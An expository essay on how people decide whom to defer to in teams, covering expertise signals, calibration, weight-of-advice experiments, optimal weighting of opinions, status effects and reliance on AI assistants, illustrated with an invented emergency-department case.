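# Whom People Defer to in Teams: Expertise Signals, Confidence and AI Assistants

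## What deference is and how people judge who is competent

Deference means adopting another's judgment in place of one's own, wholly or in large part, because of who gave it. Patients defer to doctors, and juries defer to expert witnesses. Team members defer to one another and, more recently, to AI systems that draft, diagnose and recommend. People who defer can seldom check whether the other party knows more, so they rely on signs of competence, which can be wrong. Psychologists, philosophers and management researchers all start from this problem when they study deference.

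In an invented case, a 58-year-old man comes into an emergency department with sudden chest pain and shortness of breath. The junior doctor in charge of him suspects a clot in the lung. The cardiologist on call glances at the heart tracing, says "heart attack" within seconds and types it into the notes. A nurse with twenty years in emergency care has found that his blood pressure is much lower in the left arm than in the right, and suspects a tear in the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart. The hospital's AI assistant, a language model with access to the notes, returns "heart attack, 90%" and a tidy paragraph of reasons. Blood thinners are standard treatment for a heart attack and for a clot in the lung, but they can kill a patient with a torn aorta. Nobody in the room can tell who is right without a scan, but the scanner is busy for forty minutes and the junior doctor has to decide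 now whether to give a blood thinner.

### Deference, influence and persuasion

If she orders the drug for a heart attack because a cardiologist said so, she defers to him. If he explains the tracing until she reads it his way herself, he has persuaded her. Persuasion is influence that someone exerts through arguments or wording meant to change a judgment. Influence is the broadest term and covers any change in a person's judgment caused by another's judgment or behaviour, even if unintended. For example, having heard "heart attack" first, she may see one in the tracing although nobody tried to convince her and she never chose to trust anyone. Psychologists call this effect of early information anchoring.

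Persuasion and deference are hard to tell apart from outside because both can follow the same conversation and lead to the same decision, such as an order for a drug. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical paper on how laypeople can choose between rival specialists, distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a listener in accepting its conclusion. She may understand the premises and see that they support the conclusion. Or she may not understand them, but notice that one speaker rebuts every point while the other has no rebuttals, and infer that the first probably knows more. In the second case she is deferring, even though she listened to the arguments.

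Philosophers also dispute how far deference should go. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers AI systems that outperform their users in some domain. One view, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, is that the output should replace the user's own reasons, because if the system is right more often than she is, mixing in her opinion only lowers accuracy. That argument holds only if the system has all the evidence she has, and Lange doubts that users can count on this. AI output also lacks the hesitation that helps people notice when a human expert is beyond his competence. Lange would instead have the user treat the output as a strong reason alongside her own. She would still defer by default, but hold back if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, if there are signs of bias or recurring error, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has evidence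 the system plausibly missed. The nurse's two readings are evidence of that last kind if nobody entered them in the notes.

### Competence and its signals

Competence on a task is how often a person or system gets it right, or how close they come. Goldman defines an objective expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs in a domain and the skill to apply them to new questions, and a reputational expert as someone many people believe to be an expert, rightly or wrongly. The junior doctor cannot directly see anyone's stock of true beliefs, so she has to go by expertise signals, meaning anything observers treat as a sign of competence. In *Close is clever! Spatial proximity shapes expertise attribution*, Friedrich and Linne (2026) mention academic titles, work clothes and styles of communication, and their own experiments concern how near a person stands to a relevant object. The signals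 that matter most for teams are credentials, track record, expressed confidence, speed and fluency, and the source label.

A credential is an assurance from other experts that someone has mastered what they consider fundamental. It signals competence only to people who know what it means, as Friedrich and Linne note of the doctorate. A juror who learns that a witness has a PhD may also reasonably assume that the witness is older, has more experience and holds a more prestigious job. *The Message or the Messenger* raises this as a problem for courtroom research, because an experiment meant to vary only education may also vary these other perceived traits. Rank and other social markers can also signal competence, whether or not they are relevant to the task, which is the subject of expectation states theory in sociology.

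Goldman thinks track record may be the best evidence a layperson can get, but a layperson who does not know the answers also needs a way to tell whether a specialist's past answers were right. His solution is that a question only specialists can answer now may later become one that anyone can check. Hardly anyone in 2001 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. Similarly, the scan shows who was right about the man with chest pain, so a department that recorded who said what before each scan would soon have track records for the cardiologist, the nurse and the assistant. Without such a log, people have to rely on memory, and they mostly remember the striking cases.

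How far a speaker's confidence can be trusted depends on its calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Suppose an AI assistant has given ten diagnoses at 90% confidence and six were right. A well-calibrated source would have got about nine right, so the assistant was overconfident by 30 percentage points on these ten. Ten answers are a small sample, but this result is enough for suspicion because a source that is right 90% of the time would get six or fewer right only about once in eighty tries. Eight right would be very weak evidence of overconfidence, since the same source would get eight or fewer about one time in four. Good calibration does not imply competence. A forecaster who answers every yes-or-no question with "50%" and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts do not help anyone predict the answers. The confidence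 heuristic, the rule of thumb that the more confident speaker is better informed, helps only where more confident speakers tend to be more accurate.

Speed and fluency are weaker signs of competence. Goldman allows that quick, smooth replies in a debate between specialists may suggest that a speaker has met the objections before, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound just as polished without mastering the subject. These signs are even less informative with a language model. A cardiologist who answers in seconds has perhaps seen the pattern a thousand times, whereas a model's response time depends largely on the hardware and on how much text it generates. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that these models can present fabrications in the same fluent and often confident language as facts,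 and that citations and neat structure make the output seem more authoritative. In human groups, people may also judge competence by who talks most. *Investigating contributors to performance evaluations in small groups* has members do the task alone first, so that the researchers know each person's real competence before they look at speaking time, expressiveness and likability.

A source label identifies who or what gave a piece of advice, such as "specialist", "another participant" or "AI". It is the easiest signal to study because an experimenter can print the same advice under two labels and keep everything else fixed. On a hospital ward, the label's effect is harder to isolate because people also respond to a colleague's face, tone of voice and history.

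Agreement between sources is also a signal, but it can count for less when one source has seen the other's opinion, as the assistant had seen the cardiologist's in the chest-pain case. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to work out how this affects the evidence. Suppose the cardiologist diagnoses a heart attack in 80% of the patients who have one and in 20% of similar patients who do not. His diagnosis then multiplies the odds by 80/20, or 4. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability is now 80%. An equally accurate assistant whose errors were independent of his would multiply the odds by 4 again, raising the probability to 94%. But if the assistant just repeats the diagnosis in the notes, equally often whether that diagnosis is right or wrong, the second multiplier is 1 and the probability stays at 80%.

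### The adviser-and-decider experiment

Much of the measurement in this field comes from the judge–advisor system, a procedure in which an adviser makes a recommendation and a decider, called the "judge", makes the final choice. The judge estimates a quantity, sees the adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one, sometimes with a payment for accuracy. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* lists questions such as what year the Suez Canal opened and how much a person in a photograph weighs. In newer versions, the advice comes from an AI system. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 data sets of this kind in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. They describe how experimenters present the adviser as a novice or an expert, as another participant, or as the average of several earlier participants.

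The standard result is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the decider moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 100, sees advice of 160 and settles on 130 gives the advice a weight of (130 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) explains how to interpret the values in between. If she averages the two numbers according to how precise she thinks each is, a weight of *w* implies that she treats the advice as *w*/(1 − *w*) times as precise as her own estimate. So 0.5 means she treats them as equally precise, and 0.75 means she treats the advice as three times as precise.

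The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate and unstable when the two are close. For example, a decider who goes from 100 to 105 after advice of 102 gets a weight of 2.5. If she moves away from the advice, the weight is negative. Many researchers clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stuck on Suggestions* that this can distort the average. They also discuss an alternative that divides the size of the decider's move by the sum of that move and her remaining distance from the advice. This measure always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether she moved toward the advice or away from it. A decider who starts at 100, sees advice of 160 and retreats to 70 scores 30 / (30 + 90) = 0.25, as if she had given the advice some credit, whereas the ordinary formula gives −0.5.

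An average weight of 0.5 may come from people who all moved halfway toward the advice, or from a group in which half adopted it outright and half ignored it. The weight also measures influence from any cause, including the adviser's arguments. To measure deference, an experimenter has to leave the arguments out and vary only what the decider knows about the adviser.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

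A diagnosis is a choice between options, so the junior doctor has no distance to travel. She keeps her answer or she switches. Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the outcomes by the decider's first answer, with "incorrect self-reliance" as its term for under-reliance:

| First answer | AI advice | Decider keeps her answer | Decider switches |
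|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Accuracy alone does not show these differences. A doctor who accepts every answer from an assistant that is right in 90 of 100 cases will be right 90 times, but she will also have followed all ten wrong answers. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, therefore separate reliance from appropriate reliance, which requires the user to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. To fill in the table, researchers also need to record the doctor's own answer before she sees the advice. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether she followed the advice or already agreed with it.

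Definitions of over-reliance that go by the outcome are a little unfair. Under them, a doctor who follows a source with an excellent record, on a case that gave no warning, has "over-relied" if the source turns out to be wrong, even though she may have made the best choice available. Ibrahim and colleagues define over-reliance somewhat differently, as reliance on a system beyond its warranted capabilities. They also distinguish it from trust, because over-reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude. A junior doctor may distrust an AI assistant and still accept its answer because eleven patients are waiting.

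Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated suggestion instead of searching carefully for information oneself. It is one explanation for over-reliance; haste is another. Following earlier work, Rosbach and colleagues distinguish commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong output without examining it, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. If the junior doctor orders the blood thinner based on "heart attack, 90%" and the man has a torn aorta, that is a commission error. If nobody compares the two arms because no alert about the aorta appeared, that is an omission error, which is harder to catch because there was no advice to reject.

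### Demonstrable answers and matters of judgment

How much these judgments of competence matter depends on the task. Psychologists call a problem demonstrable when members who failed to solve it would still recognise the right solution. For example, most people would hesitate if asked whether 391 is a prime number, but once somebody says "17 times 23", anyone can check the multiplication, regardless of who spoke or how confidently. *The more the merrier?* calls the process that should follow "truth wins", meaning that one member with the answer is enough. Tasks of judgment lack this property. In one exercise from the test battery in *High-performing teams*, groups imagine they are stranded on the moon and rank fifteen salvaged items by their value for survival. Groups are scored on how close they come to an expert ranking, but no member can prove to the others that the matches belong at the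 bottom.

A task can have a right answer without being demonstrable. The number of coins in a jar is a fact, but nobody can show that 412 is a better estimate than 380 until someone empties the jar and counts. Demonstrability also depends on the listeners. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* makes explicit that they must share the concepts a proof uses. The gap between the two blood pressures is a strong argument only to someone who knows what a torn aorta does to the circulation. Before the scan, the diagnosis is largely a matter of judgment, so people use signals of expertise to decide whose judgment to trust. Questions such as a career choice or an ethical dilemma have no equivalent of the scan, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that over-reliance is then harder to detect.

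### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show how much weight an adviser deserves under stated assumptions, but not how people behave. Advice experiments can isolate a cause because the experimenter changes one signal and leaves the rest alone, but they are less realistic. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 articles, about four in five of them with laboratory experiments. In the typical experiment, an anonymous stranger advises a student or layperson who decides within minutes and never meets the adviser again, whereas the junior doctor will be on shift with the cardiologist next week. Group experiments let people talk and interrupt each other, but give the experimenter less control over who says what. Trials with professionals test real skill, usually on cases where no patient is at risk.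 Organisational field studies follow managers and real decisions over months, but often rely on people's recollection of whom they consulted, and can rarely separate the effect of the advice from other influences. Accident records involve the highest stakes but have the worst sampling, because investigators study cases where deference ended badly and not those where a junior doctor deferred to the right person and the patient went home.

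## What theory says about how much weight an expert should get

How much weight an expert deserves depends on how much more accurate she is than the other members and on whether the group's members tend to make the same mistakes. For simple tasks, the best weight can be calculated if the group knows how accurate each member is. Real groups seldom know this. Sociologists have a theory of how members guess it from rank, schooling and other social markers. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who has found an expert should still give her own opinion any weight.

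### Combining two estimates

Suppose an expert and a novice each estimate the number of coins in a jar. Neither leans high or low on average, but the expert's errors have a spread of 10 coins and the novice's a spread of 20. (Spread here means the standard deviation. With bell-shaped errors, about two guesses in three land within one spread of the truth.) Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that knowing the expert guessed too high gives no hint about which way the novice missed. If the pair puts a weight of *w* on the expert's number and 1 − *w* on the novice's, the variance of the joint estimate, which is its spread squared, is

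*w*² × 10² + (1 − *w*)² × 20²

If the expert's estimates have a standard deviation of 10 and the novice's have one of 20, the variance of their weighted average is smallest when the expert's weight is 20² / (10² + 20²) = 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for the novice. The general rule is to weight each estimate in proportion to one over its variance, so someone with half the standard deviation gets four times the weight. *Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds* (Migdał et al., 2011) applies the same rule to groups of any size.

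With these weights, the joint guess has a spread of 8.9 coins, which is better than the expert's 10. The novice's poor guess still helps because her errors sometimes cancel the expert's. A plain average of the two guesses has a spread of 11.2, so the pair would do better to let the expert answer alone. The variance of a plain average is a quarter of the sum of the two variances, so it is lower than the better member's variance only if the other member's variance is less than three times as large, which means a spread less than 1.73 times as large.

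The weights need not be exact, since any weight on the expert between 0.6 and 1 gives a joint spread below 10. In an adviser-and-decider experiment with this pair, a novice decider should give the expert's advice a weight of 0.8, and an expert decider should give the novice's a weight of 0.2. So a low weight of advice is not by itself a sign of egocentric discounting, which is giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants because one favours one's own view.

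The best weights are harder to work out in a conversation, because people revise several times and hear opinions that others have already revised. Moussaïd, Noriega Campero and Almaatouq (2018), in *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, simulated three-person discussions in which a random member announces an estimate each round and the other two move some share of the way toward it. Good performers' estimates had a spread of 1 and bad performers' a spread of 5. They then searched for the shares that left the smallest average error at the end. Three equally skilled members did best by moving about 0.2 of the way toward each speaker. In a group with one bad performer, the two good ones did best by ignoring her and moving 0.2 of the way toward each other, while she moved 0.7 of the way toward them. Ignoring her loses very little accuracy, since the inverse-variance rule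 would give her only about 2% of the weight.

In another simulation, members adjusted these shares after each discussion by comparing their own first guess with the first number each colleague had announced. Members who spoke late had already taken in what the others said, so they looked more skilled than they were. A moderate bias against colleagues made the simulated groups more accurate because it offset this overestimate.

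### Yes-or-no choices

Opinions can't be averaged when the choice is between two answers, such as a heart attack and a torn aorta. Instead, each opinion multiplies the odds, as the cardiologist's diagnosis did in the earlier example of Bayes' rule. Suppose both answers are equally likely at first. An expert is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true, and two other members are each right 60% of the time. All three judge independently, and the expert says yes while the other two say no. The expert's opinion multiplies the odds of "yes" by 90/10, or 9, and each of the others divides them by 60/40, or 1.5. The odds of "yes" are then 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1, so the expert is still right with probability 0.8, although a majority vote would go against her.

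Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, which gives a voting rule. Each member's vote counts in proportion to her log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of her chance of being right to her chance of being wrong. The expert's log-odds are 2.20 and the others' are 0.41 each, so it would take six such members, all voting against her, to outvote her. In the group of three, the rule always follows the expert and is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for majority voting.

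These weights reflect a member's average accuracy, but people are surer of some answers than of others. Örnólfsson, Ahrens and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the impact of background noise on collaborative decision-making*, use a model that converts each member's stated confidence on a question to log-odds and adds them up. If everyone is well calibrated, the best weights are equal, because stated confidence already reflects how likely each member is to be right. An expert who is only 55% sure of an answer (log-odds of 0.20) should then defer to a colleague who is 95% sure (log-odds of 2.94). But if the colleague is right only 60% of the time when she claims to be 95% sure, her opinion gets about seven times the weight it deserves.

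### When people make the same mistakes

The theoretical case for large groups depends on independence. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) describes the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, which shows that a majority of independent voters is almost always right if each is somewhat better than chance and there are enough of them. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The paper adds that real opinions are often not independent. Colleagues who trained in the same place, read the same notes or heard the same person speak first can all be wrong together.

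Even a mild correlation between people's errors can make their combined judgment much less accurate. Four novices with a spread of 20 and independent errors are, on average, as accurate as one expert with a spread of 10. If the errors of any two novices have a correlation of 0.25, the spread of their average never falls below 10, however many novices there are. In the yes-or-no example, if one dissenter just repeats the other, the odds that the expert is right are 9 / 1.5 = 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86 instead of 0.80.

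The novice can add less when her errors are correlated with the expert's. In the coin example, her best weight is 0.2 with no correlation, 0.125 with a correlation of 0.25, and zero with a correlation of 0.5. The correlation would be exactly 0.5 if, for example, she started from the expert's estimate and added mistakes of her own.

Adding up log-odds without allowing for any of this is "naive" Bayesian updating, the term that *Asynchrony rescues statistically optimal group decisions from information cascades through emergent leaders* uses for its simulated group members. To do better, a group needs some idea of how often its members are wrong on the same cases, which it can learn only from a record of answers they gave separately.

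### Sharing confidence instead of accuracy

In conversation, people usually say how sure they are rather than state their error spread. Bahrami and colleagues explain the difficulty with two cricket umpires, Qodrat and Jalal, who disagree about whether a bowler's foot crossed the line. Suppose Qodrat has a good view, with a spread of 10 millimetres, and thinks the foot was 10 millimetres over. Jalal has a worse view, with a spread of 20 millimetres, and thinks it was 24 millimetres behind.

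In the weighted confidence sharing model, each umpire's confidence is the distance he thinks he saw divided by his own spread. The pair adds the two confidences, counting one side of the line as positive and the other as negative. Qodrat's confidence is 10/10 = 1 and Jalal's is 24/20 = 1.2, so the pair sides with Jalal. The inverse-variance rule divides each distance by the spread squared, which gives 10/100 = 0.10 for Qodrat and 24/400 = 0.06 for Jalal, and so favours Qodrat. Sharing confidence gives Qodrat's impression twice the weight of Jalal's, when it should get four times the weight of Jalal's. This happens because confidence combines the strength of the evidence with its reliability, and a listener cannot separate the two.

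The model also gives a formula for how well a pair will do. Let *s* be a person's sensitivity, which is inversely proportional to the spread, so that a sharper observer has a higher *s*. Each person's confidence has a spread of 1, because he has already divided by his own spread. The sum of two independent confidences therefore has a spread of √2, while the signal in it is proportional to *s*₁ + *s*₂. The sensitivity of the pair is

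*s*(pair) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

*Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* (Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel, 2021) shows that, in theory, a pair beats its better member only if the weaker member has more than about 41% (√2 − 1) of the stronger one's sensitivity. Below that, the two would do better to let the stronger one decide.

In an older model by Robert Sorkin and colleagues, members communicate their evidence and its reliability separately. The pair can then apply the inverse-variance rule, which gives it a sensitivity of the square root of *s*₁² + *s*₂². This is never lower than the better member's sensitivity, so a weak partner cannot do harm in this model. The table gives the spread of the pair's joint judgment under each rule when the better member's own spread is 10.

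| How the pair combines its impressions | Partner's spread 10 | Partner's spread 20 | Partner's spread 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 7.1 | 11.2 | 15.8 |
| Confidence sharing | 7.1 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| Evidence and reliability shared separately | 7.1 | 8.9 | 9.5 |

For equal partners, the choice of rule makes no difference. With a partner whose spread is 20, confidence sharing gets roughly half of the possible gain over the better member, and with a spread of 30, the pair does worse than its better member. Experiments with pairs of people have found results much closer to what confidence sharing predicts than to what Sorkin's model predicts. When two people disagree, adding up their confidences is the same as following the more confident one. *Does interaction matter?* found that this shortcut matches real discussion only when the two are about equally reliable.

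Migdał and colleagues extend the formula to larger groups. If a group of *n* people has one expert and the others are equally skilled, the expert should decide alone only if her sensitivity is more than 1 + √*n* times theirs. The threshold is 2.4 times in a pair, 3 times in a group of four and 4 times in a group of nine. A group's sensitivity also depends on how people join the discussion. When sixteen equally skilled people pool their confidence all at once, the group is 4 times as sensitive as any one of them. When they join one at a time, and each newcomer's confidence counts as much as that of the whole group so far, the group is only 2.4 times as sensitive, and adding more people barely helps.

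### How status becomes influence

None of these rules explains where a group gets its beliefs about who is accurate. The sociologist Joseph Berger and his colleagues developed expectation states theory at Stanford to try to explain this. *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* (Berger, Cohen and Zelditch, 1971) starts from field studies with a common pattern. On ward rounds in a psychiatric hospital, the most passive resident doctor took part more than the most assertive nurse. In B-26 bomber crews, pilots had more influence on group decisions than navigators, and navigators more than gunners. This held even when the pilot was wrong or the task was to make up a story about an ambiguous picture.

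A status characteristic is any attribute that people rank as better or worse and use to infer abilities. Some, such as reading ability, carry expectations about particular tasks. Others, which Berger and colleagues call diffuse, also carry a general expectation of competence. These include military rank, education, sex and race. The theory covers groups that want to get a task right and whose members feel free to use each other's opinions.

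In the storytelling task, the process would start when the pilot and the gunner notice that their ranks differ. Two pilots would have no difference in rank to notice, so it would play no part unless they already connected it with storytelling. Berger and colleagues call the next step the burden of proof. Although nobody has shown that rank is related to storytelling, both men act as if it is because nobody has shown that it isn't. People ignore a characteristic only if they already believe it is unrelated to the task, as most would believe of academic status if a professor and a student played basketball. The two men therefore expect the pilot to be better at storytelling as well.

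Because of those expectations, the crew asks the pilot for his ideas more often, he offers more of them, and the crew responds to them more warmly. When the two men disagree, the gunner is more likely to give way. He gets few chances to show that he is the better storyteller, so the expectations persist.

*Status Organizing Processes* (Berger, Rosenholtz and Zelditch, 1980) sets out the later version of the theory, in which group members combine all of a person's characteristics. Characteristics more closely linked to the task count for more, and each extra one pointing the same way adds less than the one before. The evidence on combining is somewhat mixed. In one experiment, people who had information about two specific abilities seemed to ignore age, but in a similar experiment with race, they used both race and ability. The review also cites studies in which status mattered less once members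 knew each other well, which suggests that track record gradually displaces status.

### The standard disagreement experiment

To test the theory, Berger's group put two people in a room with a partition between them and told each something about the other's status. On every trial, both saw a large rectangle made of small black and white ones and chose whether it had more black or more white. The experimenters used patterns with nearly equal areas of each, so participants were close to guessing, but told them that the task measured an ability called "contrast sensitivity". Signal lights then showed each person what appeared to be the partner's choice, and each made a final choice. The experimenters controlled the lights, so they could create a disagreement whenever they liked. The main measure was how often participants kept their first answer after a disagreement.

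One of these experiments used 180 Air Force staff sergeants. Those who knew only their partner's rank stayed with their own answer 81% of the time if they thought he was an airman third class, and 75% if they thought he was a captain. Another group also heard that the airman had scored lower than they had on a general classification test, or that the captain had scored higher, and their figures were 82% and 74%. A further group also heard that high scorers did better at contrast sensitivity, and the gap was wider, at 88% and 74%.

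Berger and colleagues take all of this as support for the theory. The gap with rank alone is the most interesting result because rank had no stated link to the task, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Given the variation among the 31 and 34 men in those conditions, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The other two gaps would be much less likely to arise by chance. An earlier experiment with 85 junior college students also supports the burden of proof idea. The students yielded more to a supposed Stanford student than to a supposed high school student, and telling some of them that the higher-status school did better at the task made no significant difference.

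Even when they disagreed with a captain, the sergeants kept their own answer three times in four. Someone who thought her partner was the better judge should switch after nearly every disagreement, unless she is unusually sure of what she saw. So status had some influence, but the sergeants still strongly preferred their own answers.

Later researchers summarise such results with two numbers:

share of disagreements in which people stay = *m* + *q* × expectation advantage

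Here *m* is the baseline tendency to resist influence, the expectation advantage is how much more competence a person expects of herself than of her partner, and *q* is how strongly that advantage affects behaviour. Thye and Kalkhoff (2009), in *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees*, list 28 experiments in which *m* runs from 0.50 to 0.79 and *q* from 0.005 to 0.22. In their analysis of 24 of these, *q* was higher when participants introduced themselves to each other over closed-circuit television and lower in a computerised version. The size of a status effect in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its size in another.

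Status expectations also shape how people respond to artificial agents, according to the review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026). The experiment also works on language models. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, rate film reviews and then see each other's ratings. The copy labeled "junior trainee" moved toward its partner's rating in 59% of trials, and the copy labeled "senior expert and team leader" did so in 24%. Since the copies were identical, the labels carried no information about accuracy. But "team leader" also implies authority, so the junior copy may have treated the label partly as an instruction. When Barkett gave the senior label to a weaker model, both models moved toward their partner's rating in about 75% of trials.

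If a bad cue leads the pair in the coin example to give 0.8 of the weight to the wrong person, the joint spread is 16.1, much worse than the 11.2 of a plain average. Measured by average squared error, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 beat a plain average only if the pair identifies the better member more than 75% of the time. Giving the presumed expert all the weight beats a plain average only if the pair is right about who that is more than about 92% of the time. A rank that has nothing to do with the task identifies the better member half the time, which is below both thresholds. Equal weighting loses accuracy when the group knows who is better, but it is safer when the group is guessing.

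### Should an expert's view replace one's own?

Someone who has correctly identified the expert must still decide how much weight to give her own opinion. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a legitimate authority's directive replaces the reasons a person would otherwise act on, rather than being weighed alongside them. Roughly, an authority is legitimate if she does better at what she has reason to do by following it than by working things out herself. Linda Zagzebski made a parallel claim about belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). If a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what an expert believes than by reasoning on her own, the expert's belief should replace her other reasons on that question. The AI preemptionism that Lange discusses applies this view to AI systems and rests on the same argument,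 that mixing in a less reliable opinion only lowers accuracy.

Critics such as Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy hold that an expert's opinion is evidence, often very strong evidence, and should be weighed together with everything else a person knows. Lackey objects that someone who has put aside all her own reasons has no way to notice when the expert says something absurd. Raz partly answers this by allowing that some mistakes are clear without redoing the work. For example, if one number in a column is a decimal fraction and the rest are whole numbers, anyone can see without adding them up that the total cannot be a whole number.

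As the critics say, the novice in the coin example does best by weighing the two estimates correctly, which gives a spread of 8.9, compared with 10 if she replaces her estimate with the expert's. But weighing beats replacement only if she gives her own estimate a weight below 0.4. If she weights the two equally, as people who favour their own view might, the spread is 11.2, worse than with replacement. So replacement can be the better policy for someone who knows she weighs badly, even though it discards information.

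A novice does best to replace her estimate with the expert's when hers is just the expert's with extra mistakes. In that case, the correlation between their errors is 0.5 and the best weight for her own estimate is zero. In general, her own view deserves no weight if the expert has already taken account of everything in it, but Lange doubts that users of AI systems can count on that.

For yes-or-no choices, the two views often lead to the same decision with different confidence. Suppose a member who is right 60% of the time disagrees with an expert who is right 90% of the time. She should go with the expert on either view. If she replaces her opinion with the expert's, she should be 90% sure. If she weighs both opinions, as the critics recommend, the odds are 9 / 1.5 = 6 to 1 for the expert, so she should be 86% sure. The difference matters when a mistake would be serious. A doctor who would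 give a dangerous drug only when at least 88% sure of the diagnosis would give it if she replaced her opinion with the expert's, but would wait for a scan if she weighed both.

Weighing an expert's opinion changes the answer when the decider has strong evidence that the expert lacks. Suppose the man with chest pain has either a heart attack or a torn aorta. The cardiologist's opinion makes a heart attack 9 times as likely as a tear, but the nurse's unequal blood pressure readings are 20 times as common with a tear. If the cardiologist has not seen the readings, the odds become 20 to 9 in favour of a tear, a probability of 69%, and the junior doctor should hold back the blood thinner. If he has seen them and still says heart attack, his 9 to 1 odds already include them, and she would be wrong to count them again. She should therefore ask whether he knows about the readings before she decides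 how much weight to give his opinion.

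## Experiments on taking advice from another person

In experiments, people give advice more weight when they have reason to think the adviser is good, but they usually give it less weight than its accuracy warrants. Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis combined 346 average weights of advice from 129 data sets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 39% of the way from their initial estimate to the advice. They moved 32% if the experimenter's description suggested a poor adviser, 37% if it was neutral, such as "another participant", and 48% if it suggested a good one.

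### Sensitivity and discounting

The rise from 32% to 48% shows that deciders respond to expertise signals. Most of the rise occurs between neutral and good advisers. Bailey and colleagues treat the small gap between poor and neutral advisers as no real difference, although it reached significance in one of their models (p = 0.037). They suggest that people fear bad advice from an average adviser more than they value the chance of good advice, and so treat a stranger much like a known novice. It is unclear whether deciders also noticed how good the advice was, because the researchers could code its accuracy for only about a third of the weights.

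The same figures show egocentric discounting, most clearly for neutral advisers, who are often just other participants. Some deciders are more accurate than their adviser and should move less than halfway toward the advice, but about as many are less accurate and should move further, so the average weight on advice should be about 50%. It was only 37%. For good advisers, a weight of 48% implies that deciders treated the advice as about 0.92 times as precise as their own estimate (0.48 / 0.52), so even deciders who thought their adviser was an expert trusted themselves slightly more. The 32% weight for poor advisers is not by itself evidence of discounting, since their advice may deserve no more.

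Giving too little weight to an equally accurate adviser adds little error. If two people each have an error spread of 10 and their errors are independent, their combined estimate has a spread of 7.1 when the advice gets a weight of 0.5 and 7.3 when it gets 0.37. The loss is larger when the adviser is an expert. In the coin example, a novice who gives the expert's estimate a weight of 0.48 ends up with a spread of 11.5, compared with 8.9 at the best weight and 10 if she copies the expert. So the 48% weight given to good advisers may be the larger mistake, even though it is closest to the 50% that researchers usually treat as rational.

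People may discount advice somewhat more than these averages indicate. Studies that found low weights seem to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowers the averages for poor, neutral and good advisers to 29%, 36% and 41%. Setting negative weights to zero also raises the average.

People do not discount advice on every kind of question. With neutral advisers, the average weight given to advice was 35% for questions with one definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% for subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts and ratings of a service. Bailey and colleagues suggest that people may feel less knowledgeable about uncertain questions, or may think the answer is settled by consensus. The two averages come from different sets of studies, so other differences between the studies may also contribute to the gap. The decider's age, gender and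 country's level of individualism made no detectable difference, but very few of the studies included children or people over 65.

Psychologists have several explanations for discounting. According to Ilan Yaniv, people discount advice because they know their own reasons for an estimate but not the adviser's. This fits the finding that people take more advice when a question is hard or when they say they know little about it, but people who weighted advice sensibly would do the same. Others think that people discount advice to protect their autonomy and their good opinion of themselves. If Yaniv is right, people should discount advice less when they learn more about its source, such as how sure the adviser is.

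### Why following the confident speaker can be rational

Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, illustrate the confidence heuristic with two friends, Ava and Ben, who are choosing between a Thai and an Italian restaurant. Ava's sister has eaten at both and much preferred the Thai one, while Ben knows nothing about either. The friends want to eat well and to eat together. Ava will probably speak more confidently, and Ben gains by following her even if she never gives her reasons.

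Thomas and McFadyen first proposed the heuristic using game theory. They proved that it leads to the best joint choice if people have the same interests and sound confident in proportion to the strength of their information. A used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last five more years meets neither condition, and few customers would take his confidence as evidence.

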